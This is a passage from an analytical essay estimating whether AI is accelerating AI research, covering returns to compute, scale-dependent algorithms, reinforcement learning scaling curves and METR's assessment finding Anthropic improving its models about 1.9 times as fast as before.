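- the number of ECI points gained when software efficiency rises by a given proportion

If the product is above 1, each improvement in AI leads to a larger one, so progress accelerates even if other inputs don't grow. If it is below 1, progress slows once those inputs stop growing.

They set r to 1 because they estimate that software efficiency and research effort both tripled each year. They set the third quantity to 6.5, so a tenfold gain in efficiency adds about 15 points to the public version of the index. The product then exceeds 1 if each extra point raises research effort by more than 1 ÷ 6.5, or about 15%. Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point more than Opus 4.7, so switching to it would have to make Anthropic's research about 15% more productive to reach that threshold.

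The actual gain appears to have been smaller. Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in February 2025, when AI's benefit to engineers was close to zero. Anthropic's staff have since reported a fourfold gain from its Mythos model. Spread over 16 points, that is about 9% per point. Cunningham and colleagues think the fourfold figure is very likely too high.

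The conclusion depends heavily on the threefold estimate of software progress. With Ho's tenfold estimate and the same growth in effort, r would be 2.1 and the threshold would fall to about 7%, below the 9% gain. But the 9% applies to engineers' work, while the threshold applies to all research effort, including experiments. If labour accounts for half of that effort, the gain is about 4% per point, which is still below the 7% threshold.

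These estimates suggest that AI could not yet have kept progress on trend by itself if hiring and compute had stopped growing. The 9% is an average over more than a year, during which AI was becoming more useful. In July 2026, OpenAI reported that the share of its research compute going to internal coding models had grown 100-fold in six months, so the most recent points on the index have probably added more research effort than the earlier ones.

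## Does further compute now bring larger returns than before?

The main argument against a lower default is that each increase in compute now produces more progress than it used to, so the default rate could hold steady while compute growth slows. Returns to compute probably did rise in 2024, when companies began to spend heavily on reinforcement learning. But a baseline drawn from 2024 and 2025 already includes that rise, and there is little sign of a further rise that doesn't depend on AI's help.

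Nobody seems to have published the whole argument, though its premises have been published. In May 2025, Redwood Research judged that extra compute was producing larger gains in reinforcement learning than in pretraining. According to *METR Time Horizons*, time horizons went from growing three- or fourfold a year to growing tenfold, while compute costs grew no faster than before. On a logarithmic scale, that is roughly 1.8 times as much progress for the same growth in compute.

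Davidson comes closest to stating the argument. Anthropic's progress sped up while growth in its training compute did not. Unless hiring or growth in experiment compute also sped up, either research labour increased or the same research inputs began to produce more progress. The more someone doubts that AI caused the speed-up, the more they should believe that progress has become easier. METR thinks factors other than AI probably helped speed up progress in late 2025.

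Davidson was asking whether AI research could become self-accelerating. Applying the point to the default rate takes one more step:

progress from compute per year = progress per doubling of compute × doublings per year

Fourfold annual growth is two doublings a year, while 2.5-fold growth, the recent rate for chip sales, is about 1.3. If each doubling now adds 50% more progress than it used to, 1.3 doublings bring about as much progress as two did before. The argument therefore holds only if progress per doubling is higher than it was in the baseline years. Compute can become "more valuable" without raising progress per doubling.

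### Better algorithms with the same slope

A company whose algorithms become three times as efficient gets as much from 1,000 chips as it used to get from 3,000. If it then buys another 1,000, its effective compute rises from 3,000 to 6,000. That is one doubling, just as going from 1,000 to 2,000 was with the old algorithms. In symbols, with A for the efficiency of the algorithms and C for training compute,

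capability = γ × log(A × C) = γ × log A + γ × log C

Doubling C adds γ × log 2 to capability, whatever the value of A. A single extra chip also adds no more than before, because its contribution is proportional to γ/C, which doesn't depend on A and shrinks as the stock of chips grows. The better algorithms raised capability, but that gain already counts as software progress.

Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* draws this case as a line of capability against compute that shifts sideways without getting steeper. The Llama and Qwen families in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* are consistent with this, as their slopes are similar despite different algorithms. However, both families are conventional language models from 2024, so comparing them can't show whether reasoning training later made the line steeper.

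Better algorithms also reduce the compute each experiment needs, as Forethought points out, so researchers can run more experiments on the same chips. This was equally true in the baseline years, so the historical pace already reflects it. If algorithms become three times as efficient every year, each chip can run three times as many experiments of a given kind as it could the year before. For the pace to rise, algorithms would have to start improving faster, which is what the argument was supposed to explain.

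### Algorithms that gain from scale

Some new methods do make the line steeper. A language model's error in predicting text, its loss, falls with training compute roughly as

L − L₀ = k × C^(−α)

Here L₀ is the loss that no model can avoid, because text is partly unpredictable. Suppose a new method raises the exponent from α to 1.2α. Ten times the compute then multiplies the avoidable loss by 10^(−1.2α), a reduction that used to take 10^1.2, or about 16, times the compute. If compute grows fourfold in a year, those two doublings would reduce the avoidable loss by the same factor as 2.4 doublings did before. This real increase in returns would raise the default rate for as long as the higher exponent held.

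Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, looked for such methods after finding that ordinary improvements explained too little of the 22,000-fold gain in training efficiency that an earlier study had estimated for 2012 to 2023. They took a small modern language model, swapped out one component at a time, and measured how much compute the altered model needed to reach the same loss. Most components improved efficiency by less than a factor of two. The gains also overlapped. Multiplying them together, including the switch from an older design, predicts a 21.7-fold improvement, but the measured total was 7.9-fold.

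That older design, the LSTM, processes text one word at a time and was standard before 2017. Nearly all current language models use its replacement, the Transformer. Gundlach and colleagues trained both at a range of sizes and found an α of 0.067 for LSTMs and 0.093 for Transformers. On those figures, halving the avoidable loss takes about 31,000 times the compute with an LSTM and about 1,700 times with a Transformer. The Transformer's advantage grew from 7.9-fold at a modest level of performance to 29-fold at a better one.

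Gundlach and colleagues identify one other scale-dependent change, in how developers divide a compute budget between a bigger model and more text. The influential Kaplan scaling laws of 2020 allocated too much compute to model size. The "Chinchilla" research of 2022 corrected this, and the correction helped more in bigger training runs. Together, the two changes make up 88% of the improvement that Gundlach and colleagues can account for at 2023 compute levels, measured in logarithms. They reconstruct a total gain of 3,360-fold at that scale, but only about 20-fold for training runs around a million times smaller.

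These totals extrapolate far beyond the experiments, which used at most about 10^18 operations, to a 2023 training run of about 10^22. The 10^22 figure comes from a trend across notable models, and the most capable models of 2023 used much more. If the gap between the two values of α were a quarter smaller or larger, the total gain could range from 485-fold to 35,860-fold. Researchers have also spent far more effort tuning large Transformers than large LSTMs, so a well-tuned LSTM might scale better than this one did. The finding that returns depend on scale seems much more reliable than any of the totals.

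### Has the line become steeper lately?

The Transformer dates from 2017 and the Chinchilla correction from 2022, so a baseline that starts in 2023 already benefits from both. Gundlach and colleagues also tested a Transformer without the main refinements made since 2017. They found that α was 0.089 without the refinements and 0.093 with them. Taken literally, this means that increasing compute tenfold now helps as much as increasing it about 11-fold would with the older model. Gundlach and colleagues treat this difference as negligible.

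A better candidate for a recent increase is the mixture of experts, a design in which only part of the network processes each piece of text. Gundlach and colleagues assign it a constant twofold gain, taken from earlier research. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* argues that the gain is probably larger and grows with compute. It cites one estimate of sevenfold at 10^22 operations and another of 20-fold at 10^20. The sizes are inconsistent, since the larger gain is at the smaller scale, but both studies found that the gain increased with compute.

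Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, illustrates the effect with made-up numbers, in which mixture of experts gives a 1.1-fold gain at 10^20 operations and a fourfold gain at 10^25. Even that difference would raise returns by only 11%, so a tenfold increase in compute would achieve what a 13-fold increase did before.

Some methods reduce the returns to further compute. Forethought cites research in which filtering the training data helps small models but eventually harms large ones, so a company that kept filtering as its models grew would see its returns fall.

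Larger returns to compute also help only a company that trains with more compute. Many companies' training runs hardly grew between 2023 and 2025, yet their models kept improving. Epoch AI thinks better data is probably an easier explanation for this progress than scale-dependent algorithms. Better data might itself increase the returns to compute, but nobody has shown that it did.

### Higher returns make a slowdown more costly

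If algorithms work better at larger scales, some of what looks like software progress is old algorithms running on more compute. Forethought uses figures from an earlier version of Gundlach and colleagues' paper to compare two developers between 2017 and 2025. One increased its training compute in line with the trend across notable models, and its algorithmic efficiency rose 21,400-fold, doubling about every 7 months. The other kept its training compute at 10^18 operations, and its efficiency rose 155-fold, doubling about every 13 months. Keeping compute fixed would therefore have roughly halved the rate of algorithmic progress.

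This makes a lower default more likely if compute growth slows. If software supplies half of progress and keeps its pace, halving compute growth reduces the default from 1.0 to 0.75, as estimated earlier. If half of that software progress comes from scale, the default falls to 0.63. If 88% does, it falls to 0.53, close to the 0.50 that would result if all progress slowed in proportion to compute.

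A forecaster can count the growing advantage of a scale-dependent algorithm as software progress or as a higher return to compute, but not as both. Gundlach and colleagues show that the same series of mixture-of-experts models improves by about 63% a year relative to LSTMs but not at all relative to ordinary Transformers. Software progress measured against an old design already includes the growing advantage, so a forecaster who also raises the return to compute counts it twice.

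Davidson guesses that the problem is small for the figures AI companies use internally. Companies probably measure algorithmic progress every few months. They would then compare each new method, at roughly the current scale, with the one it replaces, and the figures would leave out its growing advantage over much older methods. Outsiders can't confirm this, so Davidson wants companies to publish the relevant data. Published estimates that span many years may include that growing advantage, though.

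Slower compute growth might also make new algorithms harder to find. Some methods look useless or even harmful in small tests and help only at large scale. Others stop working as they are scaled up, and Epoch AI cites Alex Paino, who helped pretrain GPT-4.5, on how common this is. Epoch AI's *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities?* concludes that the largest past advances needed a lot of compute to develop and validate. A critic in the paper's online discussion replies that researchers first developed the three largest advances on its list at tiny scale.

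The evidence on the Transformer favours the critic, because the Transformer was already several times as efficient as the LSTM in the smallest experiments. The Chinchilla correction better supports the other side. According to Forethought, the old and new ways of dividing compute perform about equally well at 10^20 operations, so the new one would have brought little benefit in a run of that size.

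Forethought also raises the possibility that returns could rise even if compute grows more slowly. If each new scale of compute makes a new set of algorithms useful, the next set could bring larger gains than the last. That can't be ruled out, but it is mostly a reason to trust past rates less as a guide, since future rates could be higher or lower. It doesn't provide an estimate of how much higher the default should be.

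### A second place to spend compute

Reinforcement learning can raise returns without making any existing line steeper. Suppose that

capability = a × log(pretraining compute) + b × log(reinforcement learning compute)

Before 2024, when companies used very little reinforcement learning, doubling the budget added a × log 2. A company that does plenty of both pretraining and reinforcement learning can double both and add (a + b) × log 2. This would be a lasting increase in returns, provided that pretraining still adds as much as it did before.

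The increase would look larger at first, while companies expanded reinforcement learning from a low base. Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025) note in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* that OpenAI used more than ten times as much reinforcement learning compute for o3 as for o1, and that xAI made a similar increase from Grok 3 to Grok 4. DeepSeek used only 3.75% as much compute for R1-Zero's reinforcement learning as for its pretraining.

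Time horizons suggest that progress became 1.8 times as fast as before 2024. If reinforcement learning compute grew 40-fold a year while pretraining compute grew fourfold, b would only have to be about a third of a to produce that speedup. Once reinforcement learning compute could grow no faster than other compute, progress would settle at about 1.3 times its pre-2024 pace. If reinforcement learning compute had grown only tenfold a year, b would have to be about half of a, and progress would settle at 1.5 times the pre-2024 pace. New uses of compute could therefore raise the default rate 30–50% above its pre-2024 level and still leave it about 20–30% below the pace of 2024 and 2025.

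This assumes that each tenfold increase in reinforcement learning compute adds the same amount. Khatri and colleagues tested that by training models on mathematics problems for more than 400,000 hours of chip time in total. They describe the results with an S-shaped curve:

share of possible gain achieved = 1 ÷ (1 + (C_mid/C)^B)

Here C is the compute spent on reinforcement learning, C_mid is the amount that brings half of the possible gain, and B sets how steep the curve is. With B at 1, raising C from 1% to 10% of C_mid brings about 8% of the possible gain. The next two tenfold increases bring about 41% each, and the one after that brings about 8%. A company near the start of the curve would see returns rise and might expect them to keep rising, but they would later fall just as sharply.

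When Khatri and colleagues fitted the curve to the first half of a run of 100,000 chip-hours, it closely predicted the second half. But better methods could raise the ceiling. More precise arithmetic in the model's final layer raised the ceiling from 52% of problems solved to 61%, and a larger model also had a higher ceiling. The curve assumes a fixed model and a fixed set of training problems, and no model can solve more than 100% of them. A company that keeps building larger models and finding harder problems can keep starting new curves, though it has to pay for both.

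*How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (2026) finds that a straight line on a logarithmic scale also fits such data very well, because the plateau usually appears only with far more compute than most researchers have. Extrapolations from these fits were reliable in mathematics up to about twice the compute used for fitting, but varied more in coding and planning. The results support roughly constant returns over the range that outsiders can test. The leading companies use much more compute, so they could be closer to the plateau.

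In May 2025, Redwood Research guessed that performance on software engineering tasks would keep rising in a roughly straight line for at least another hundredfold to thousandfold increase in reinforcement learning compute. It also estimated that companies had enough compute for about 30 times as much reinforcement learning as o3 had used, which covers only one and a half generations of models if each uses ten times as much as the last. The unusually fast growth in reinforcement learning compute could therefore end long before the returns to each tenfold increase diminish. At the time, a shortage of suitable training tasks limited this growth more than chips did.

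The gains from reinforcement learning may also depend on scale. A model has to succeed at a task occasionally before training can reward the success, so the method does little for very small models. Forethought thinks these gains probably grow with compute but says there is no conclusive evidence. If they do, more pretraining would also raise the return to reinforcement learning, and progress per doubling could be higher than a + b implies. Slower growth in pretraining would then reduce the gains from both pretraining and reinforcement learning.

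A harder problem for the argument is that a may have fallen just as b appeared. Redwood Research reported that two models with unusually large pretraining runs, GPT-4.5 and Grok 3, didn't seem much better than models trained with much less compute. Developers may have been running out of good text, or more text of the same quality may have added little. In either case, some of the gain from reinforcement learning would only have made up for smaller returns from pretraining.

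Newer evidence is more favorable to pretraining. *Over eight months of progress in two* attributes much of the jump in capability that came with Anthropic's Mythos model to larger or better pretraining, with a training run of perhaps 10^27 operations. The long-run trend would predict roughly that much compute, so an ordinary increase in compute seems to have brought an unusually large gain. But the compute figure is speculative, and if the pretraining was better rather than larger, the gain came from software.

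### Computation at the time of use

Reasoning models also use more computation on each answer. Epoch AI cites an estimate that, on difficult science and mathematics questions, early reasoning models performed about as well as conventional models trained with ten times as much compute. With training compute growing fourfold a year, a tenfold increase takes about 20 months. However, this is a one-time gain and does not raise the rate of progress afterward.

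To keep raising the rate this way, companies would have to keep increasing the computation behind each answer. A company pays to train a model once, but longer answers add to its costs every time someone uses the model. The recent growth in capacity to run AI agents helps, but companies can't use the same extra capacity both to serve more customers and to produce longer answers. Of the ways compute could have become more productive, this one seems least likely to support a permanently higher default rate.

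### Faster researchers make experiments more valuable

AI could also increase returns by helping researchers choose better experiments and learn more from them. Tadepalli writes, "Each input is only as useful as the other allows". The usual production function for the rate of software progress is k × L^a × E^(1−a), where a is again the weight on labour. One more unit of experiment compute therefore adds (1−a) × k × (L/E)^a to that rate. If a is 0.5, nine times the research labour makes each extra unit of experiment compute three times as productive.

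But the growth of combined research effort is

a × growth rate of L + (1−a) × growth rate of E

and the level of L does not appear in it. Doubling experiment compute makes software progress 41% faster whether researchers work at their old speed or nine times as fast. With Tadepalli's weights of 0.55 for labour and 0.45 for compute, the figure is 37% in both cases. A given slowdown in experiment compute costs the same proportion of progress as before.

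The result changes if labour and experiments are harder to substitute for each other. One formula with this property is

rate of software progress = k × 1 ÷ (0.5/L + 0.5/E)

The table compares the two formulas with equal weights, starting from L = E = 1 and a rate of 1.0.

| | Rate with nine times the labour | Gain from doubling experiments, old labour | Gain from doubling experiments, nine times the labour |
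|---|---|---|---|
| Easier to substitute (Cobb-Douglas) | 3.0 | 41% | 41% |
| Harder to substitute | 1.8 | 33% | 82% |

Returns to experiment compute do rise with the second formula, because faster researchers have run short of experiments. This shortage also reduces what their extra labour achieves, so the rate is 1.8 instead of 3.0.

Whichever formula is right, this increase belongs to AI's effect on progress. The default excludes AI's help, so labour goes back to 1 and doubling experiments is worth 33% again. A forecaster who puts the 82% into the default has included part of the AI speed-up in the rate that is supposed to measure it. (How much Anthropic expanded its experiment compute is a matter for a later section.)

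Without AI, the second formula implies that returns fall over time, because compute has grown faster than staff. If experiment compute grows fourfold a year and the workforce 2.3-fold, a 1% increase in experiments initially makes research 0.5% faster. After three years it makes research only 0.16% faster, because people have become the scarcer input. A slowdown in experiment compute would then slow research less, but the default rate of progress would already have been falling before the slowdown began.

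Labour and experiments can probably substitute for each other more easily than the second formula implies. Forethought's *Could Advanced AI Accelerate the Pace of AI Progress?* reports interviews with AI researchers about a future with abundant AI labour. The researchers expected experiment compute to be a bottleneck, but thought AI could learn much more from the same compute by designing better experiments or running smaller ones. Their estimates of overall progress ranged from 2 to 20 times the normal pace. Under the second formula, unlimited labour could at most double the pace of software progress.

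### How much would returns have to rise?

Only larger returns to compute or a new way to spend it can raise the default rate of progress. The table shows how much returns would have to increase to keep the default at its old level when compute growth slows from fourfold a year. In the middle column, software either keeps its pace or benefits equally from the higher returns. In the last column, software supplies half of progress and slows in proportion to compute, so higher returns to training compute have to make up for both slowdowns.

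| Compute growth per year | Increase needed | Increase needed if software also slows |
|---|---|---|
| 3x | 1.3-fold | 1.5-fold |
| 2.5x | 1.5-fold | 2.0-fold |
| 2x | 2.0-fold | 3.0-fold |
| 1.4x | 4.1-fold | 7.2-fold |

The switch from LSTMs to Transformers made the scaling line 39% steeper, if the small experiments are right. Another change of that size would offset a slowdown in compute growth from fourfold to about 2.7-fold, as long as software progress continued at the same pace. Nothing since 2023 has clearly had as large an effect on the slope. With the hypothetical figures for mixture of experts, the change in slope would only offset a slowdown to 3.5-fold growth.

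Reinforcement learning can still add to progress, but how much depends on the baseline. Relative to the years before 2024, a lasting 30–50% increase in returns could offset a slowdown in compute growth to between 2.9-fold and 2.5-fold. So if the default is the older, slower trend, slower compute growth need not soon pull progress below it. This argument doesn't work for the 2024–25 pace, which already includes the higher returns and a temporary boost from expanding reinforcement learning so quickly. To keep up that pace with slower compute growth, companies would need another new way to use compute, or much larger gains from each increase in compute.

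METR's findings at Anthropic allow for somewhat higher returns to compute. If causes other than AI supplied 20% of the increase in pace, the default has risen to 1.18. Even if higher returns to compute accounted for that whole rise, they would offset only a slowdown in compute growth to about 3.2-fold.

A single increase in returns also makes up for only one slowdown, so returns have to keep rising if compute growth keeps falling. *Slowdown After 2028* describes a severe case, in which companies can no longer raise their spending and growth in training systems drops from 3.55-fold to 1.4-fold a year. Returns would then have to rise about 3.7-fold to keep progress on its old path. That is roughly double the apparent increase in 2024 and 2025, even before subtracting the temporary part of that increase.

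## What did the measurement at Anthropic find, and against which baseline?

The observed rate of 1.9 in the earlier calculations comes from METR's assessment of Anthropic, which found that the company's models improved almost twice as fast in the year to October 2026 as they had from March 2024 to October 2025. The baseline is Anthropic's own rate of improvement in the earlier period, with whatever hiring, hardware and AI help it had then. It isn't an estimate of how fast Anthropic would be moving today without AI. The figure also depends on where the analyst puts the break between the two periods and which models are included.

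### The first estimate, in April 2026

A system card is an AI company's report on a new model's abilities and risks. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview, dated 7 April, introduced the AECI as a way to detect acceleration. Anthropic used Epoch AI's method and added its own test results to the public ones. The combined data cover about 300 models, mostly from Epoch AI's public set, and hundreds of benchmarks, mostly internal. Only a few models and tests link the two sets, so a model's AECI score isn't directly comparable with its public score.

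Anthropic measured its pace using the highest-scoring configuration of each model that set a new company record. It fitted one straight line to the models before a chosen break and another to those after it, then divided the later slope by the earlier one. It tried three breaks, one at each of the three models before Mythos, and got ratios from 1.86 to 4.3.

The range is so wide because the later line has very little data behind it. With the break at Opus 4.5, the pace goes from 15.5 AECI points a year to 28.8. With the break at Opus 4.6, it goes from 15.7 to 67.4, but the later line then covers only the 61 days between that model's release and the announcement of Mythos. Over so short a period, the ratio of the later pace to the earlier one depends heavily on the date used for Mythos, even though the research behind the model is the same. If Anthropic had announced Mythos a month later with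 the same score, the ratio would have been about 2.9. Anthropic's staff had an early version by 24 February, and if that version was already as good as the final one, dating Mythos from then would raise the ratio to nearly 14.

The Mythos score is uncertain too. Anthropic refitted the index 100 times, each time with a random 80% of the benchmarks, and the error bars for Mythos stayed large. Most benchmarks were too easy for the model, so they provided little information about how far ahead it was. The upward bend remained when Anthropic removed groups of benchmarks or models, but its size varied considerably.

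Anthropic accepted that its progress had sped up but denied that AI had doubled the rate. Its most direct evidence came from interviews with the researchers behind the advances it could identify, who confirmed that they had made them without much help from the AI models of the time. Readers can't check this because Anthropic considers the advances too sensitive to describe. Anthropic also reasoned that any AI help in building Mythos must have come from earlier, weaker models. By its estimate, even the fourfold productivity gain that staff reported from Mythos would less than double the rate of progress. When Anthropic followed up on early reports that Mythos had made major research contributions on its own, it found that the contributions were real but smaller than people had thought.

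The argument about earlier models is good, but it limits what the April measurement can show. A slope that ends at Mythos gives almost no evidence of how much Mythos later sped up research.

Anthropic also argues that if the slope shows no acceleration in overall progress, one can be reasonably sure that AI isn't accelerating it. This inference holds only if the default rate hasn't fallen, because a falling default rate can cancel out AI's help and leave the trend straight.

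### Was Anthropic catching up?

Ramez Naam objected that Claude models had previously been below other companies' trend, so part of the Mythos jump was Anthropic catching up. On a rough reading of Anthropic's chart, Opus 4.6 scored about 153 points and Mythos about 161, a gain of eight. At about 15 points a year, 2.5 points of that gain would ordinarily be expected in the two months between them. If Claude models had been three points behind the industry, catching up would explain another three, leaving only 2.5 points of unusual progress at the frontier.

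Naam also had a Claude model convert the Mythos score to the public scale, which made the jump look less impressive. The conversion may be unreliable, because its score for Claude 3 Opus doesn't seem to match the public one.

Even if Naam is right about the gap, Anthropic's ratio could still be correct. Anthropic compared itself with its own past, and a company that closes a gap has sped up by that standard. The gap would change the forecast, though, because a company can close it only once and can learn from its rivals while doing so. Ryan Greenblatt expected larger or better pretraining to explain much of the jump, an explanation that doesn't require a gap. By November, Anthropic's models had become the frontier, as nostalgebraist puts it, and the faster pace had continued. Catching up may explain part of the jump in April, but it can't explain the progress Anthropic made after taking the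 lead.

A better reason to doubt a lasting change in April was that Opus 4.7, which Anthropic announced nine days after Mythos, scored close to the old trend. Anthropic's refitted line, through eight models up to Opus 4.6, rose by 13.6 points a year. Opus 4.7 was 1.0 point above the line, within the error bars, while Mythos was 5.8 points above it, or about five months ahead. Anthropic's slope calculation excluded Opus 4.7 because it scored lower than Mythos and so didn't set a record.

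The refit also lowered the baseline. In the Mythos system card, Anthropic had estimated the slope up to Opus 4.6 at 15.7 points a year. The estimate in the next system card was 13% lower, although nobody had learned anything new about how quickly Anthropic worked in 2024. Dividing a later pace by the new estimate gives a ratio 15% higher than before, unless the refit also reduced the later pace.

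### Eleven weeks inside the company

METR had access to far more information than a system card usually contains. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR staff worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October, with the equivalent of about two and a half people working full-time. They interviewed about fifteen employees and examined data on benchmarks, training compute, headcount and AI use. They also saw results for unreleased models, Anthropic's own analyses of how much AI was speeding up its work, and its forecasts for a future model. METR took no payment but used Anthropic's models for free, mostly to analyse the data.

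Lorica notes that METR couldn't freely use Anthropic's internal systems or unreleased models. Anthropic also had the right to redact non-public information from the published report, while METR had the right to disclose that information had been redacted and whether the findings depended on it.

Anthropic used that right extensively. METR could state its main conclusions freely, but Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, on the grounds that it could help other AI developers. METR published a table of the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss. It warned that much of the hidden evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that researchers at both organisations were very unsure how to combine it, so the redacted evidence may not be conclusive. The AECI chart is the main thing outsiders can still check.

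On that chart, scores since October 2025 rise 1.9 times as fast as in the baseline period, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Anthropic therefore made roughly two years of progress at its old pace in one year. When METR varied the analysis, for example in how it treated the benchmarks, its estimates ran from 1.1, which would mean hardly any acceleration, to 2.9. This range is wider than the confidence interval because the interval covers only the uncertainty within one way of doing the analysis.

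Overall, METR judges that Anthropic is probably improving its models about twice as fast as before on well-specified tasks (those with a clear goal and a clear way to judge the result). It wouldn't be surprised if the true figure were closer to 1.3 or 3 times. This judgement also rests on the redacted evidence, and *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) attributes it to most of the METR staff who worked on the assessment.

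The pseudonymous *dprkay's Shortform* (2026) puts the new trend on METR's chart at 29 points a year, which, given the ratio of 1.9, implies about 15 before October 2025. Anthropic's April calculation gave nearly the same slopes, 15.5 before and 28.8 after, with the break at Opus 4.5, a model from November 2025. So the more modest of the April fits described the following months quite well, while the 67.4 points a year from the fit with the break at Opus 4.6 didn't last. The close match is partly luck, because refits change the index. But if Mythos had been just a one-off jump, the later slope should have dropped as more models came out, and it didn't.

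### How the internal models changed the picture

Mowshowitz thinks the internal models rule out a single jump at Mythos with an otherwise unchanged rate of progress, because those models continue the steeper line. He considers the single jump a valid reading of the public data alone, though he always doubted it. He also traces the rise in the estimated speed-up, from 1.5 or more in Anthropic's system card for Opus 5.5 to about 1.7 in its card for a Haiku model, and then to about 1.9 with the recent internal models added.

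However, internal models can make progress look faster if the analysis treats the two periods differently. A company tests a model internally before releasing it. If the baseline uses release dates but the newest points are unreleased models dated by when Anthropic tested them, the later period includes progress that the public would see only in the next one. At 29 points a year, one month of release delay equals 2.4 points. Subtracting that from a year's gain leaves 26.6 points, or 1.7 times the old pace, so a one-month delay could account for the whole difference between 1.7 and 1.9.

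Companies do their research with the models they have, released or not, so internal results are still the better measure of research progress, as long as the baseline includes them too.

dprkay had Claude Opus 5.5 redraw METR's chart in several ways. One version has a jump at Mythos followed by a slope 1.63 times the earlier one. Another gives a ratio of 1.69 by assuming that Mythos took ten weeks to affect progress, since researchers need time to learn how to use a new model and to train its successor. The result also depends on the choice of model family. The Opus models alone improve by 34.8 points a year, more than twice the old pace.

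dprkay suspects that Anthropic was training the newer Opus models on the outputs of Mythos, which would let them catch up with it quickly. That can't continue for long. If Opus models kept gaining 34.8 points a year and Mythos models 27 to 29, the Opus line would soon cross the Mythos line. Either the Opus trend will flatten or the Mythos trend will have to get steeper.

The jump-plus-slope version matters because it lowers the forecast without changing the past year's result. If about four of the year's 29 points came from a one-off jump, the remaining 25 are 1.6 times the old pace, close to dprkay's 1.63. Anthropic would still have made 1.9 years of progress in one year. But without another jump, a forecaster should expect only 1.6 years of progress the next year, before allowing for any further help from AI.

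Still, with so few points, adding a jump will usually improve the fit because it gives the lines more freedom. dprkay doesn't offer a test of which version best predicts later models, like the one Epoch AI ran on the 2024 break. METR is confident that training compute didn't grow any faster, which is also some evidence against a jump. But dprkay points out that a model could get an unusually large share of compute without any change in the long-run growth rate.

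dprkay's own guess is that Anthropic was moving at about 1.5 times its old pace for much of 2026 and reached roughly double only recently. METR's two straight lines can't distinguish this from a steady 1.9 since October 2025. If dprkay is right, 1.9 overstates the pace at the start of the year and understates where it was heading by the end.

### Why other companies' models lower the estimate

Including models from all developers reduces METR's estimate from 1.9 to 1.4. METR offers two possible explanations for the gap, according to Bot Mutiny. Anthropic may have been doing better before October 2025 than its own data suggest, or it may tune its models to benchmarks less than its competitors do.

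The first reading doesn't require a large error, but the error has to be in the scores around October 2025, where the baseline ends. If every old Claude score were four points too low, the old slope would stay the same. At about 15 points a year, Anthropic gained roughly 24 points over the 19 months of the baseline, then 29 in the following year. If only the scores around October 2025 were four points too low, the corrected gains would be 28 and 25. The old pace would then be 17.8 points a year, the new pace 25, and the ratio 1.4. Four points are about three months of progress at the old pace, so misjudging Anthropic's October 2025 level by three months of progress would be enough to explain the whole gap.

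The second reading depends on the index estimating a benchmark's difficulty from the results of all the models in the data. If competitors train their models towards a particular benchmark, those models do well on it and the index underestimates its difficulty. A Claude model that does equally well without such training then gets too low a score. This lowers the measured acceleration only if the effect is stronger for recent models than for older ones, since a constant penalty would not change the slopes.

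If Anthropic's old figures were too low, 1.4 is the better estimate of how much the company sped up, but if its competitors tune their models to benchmarks more than Anthropic does, 1.9 is better. nostalgebraist provides some support for the higher figure. The public index for Anthropic's models also shows a roughly twofold break in late 2025, so the break doesn't depend on Anthropic's private benchmarks or unreleased models. The public data are sparse, though, and a public index is at least as exposed to benchmark tuning as a private one.

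The companies' different histories may also matter. The industry's fastest progress had begun by 2024, mainly at OpenAI. If the all-developer figure partly reflects the best models from any company, its baseline would include OpenAI's acceleration, so we would expect a smaller increase afterwards. In that case 1.4 and 1.9 could both be right, because 1.4 would measure how much the frontier sped up and 1.9 how much Anthropic did.

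### What "twice as fast" compares

People measure METR's finding against different baselines and so get different multipliers. For example, Chan and Huamani (2026) write in the Associated Press article *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* that Anthropic is moving about twice as fast as a year earlier.

| Pace used as the baseline | Multiplier |
|---|---|
| Anthropic from March 2024 to October 2025 | 1.9 |
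| Anthropic in the twelve months before October 2025 | 1.9, if its earlier pace was steady |
| Anthropic in November 2025 | 1.0 |
| METR's version with models from all developers | 1.4 |
| Anthropic in 2026 without AI's help | Unknown |

The third row follows from METR's chart, which has a single straight line from October 2025 onward, so the pace in November 2025 is the same as the pace a year later. If the pace rose during 2026, as dprkay guesses, the multiplier in that row would be about 1.3. In either case, "twice as fast as a year ago" is accurate only if the comparison is with the average pace over a period that had ended by then.

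Only the last row is about the default rate, and another figure near 2 that came out at the same time doesn't belong there. Brinsa recounts that in August, Anthropic's public risk report put the speed-up from AI at less than a factor of 2. In a private version, Anthropic gave a central estimate only slightly under 2, which it thought was more likely too high than too low, but added that the true figure could plausibly exceed 2. METR calculated that one of Anthropic's leading indicators implied an acceleration of 1.97.

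Anthropic's August statement was about how much AI was speeding up its research, whereas the AECI ratio compares the company's progress in two periods. The two figures would have to agree only if nothing but AI's contribution had changed between the periods and the August figure covered all of progress, including the part that comes from training compute. (METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) examines what the August estimate meant for the company's safety threshold, which a later section covers.)

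The baseline period was fast for the industry, but apparently not for Anthropic. nostalgebraist finds no acceleration in Anthropic's models in 2024, so there is little reason to reduce its old pace to two thirds, as one might for the industry. The AECI comparison can't confirm or rule out an acceleration in 2024, because its baseline starts only in March of that year.

Anthropic's earlier pace could instead be too low a baseline, if the gains from reasoning training reached its models late. The next section covers how much of the increase came from AI.

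The industry-wide time-horizon trend shows no such doubling. Its pace in November 2026 was about the same as METR had estimated from its older tasks for models released since 2024. Anthropic could still have doubled its own pace over those months if it started out slower than the companies then setting the records.

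## How much of the measured acceleration is due to AI?

AI probably caused most of the acceleration at Anthropic by October 2026, though its share may have been much smaller a year earlier. Splitting the increase between AI and other causes requires the default rate for the same months, because a boost from another source in late 2025 could have faded by the following autumn. Evidence on how much faster researchers now work suggests a default close to Anthropic's old pace or somewhat above it. A default 30% below that pace would require implausibly large gains in research labour.

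### METR's 80%

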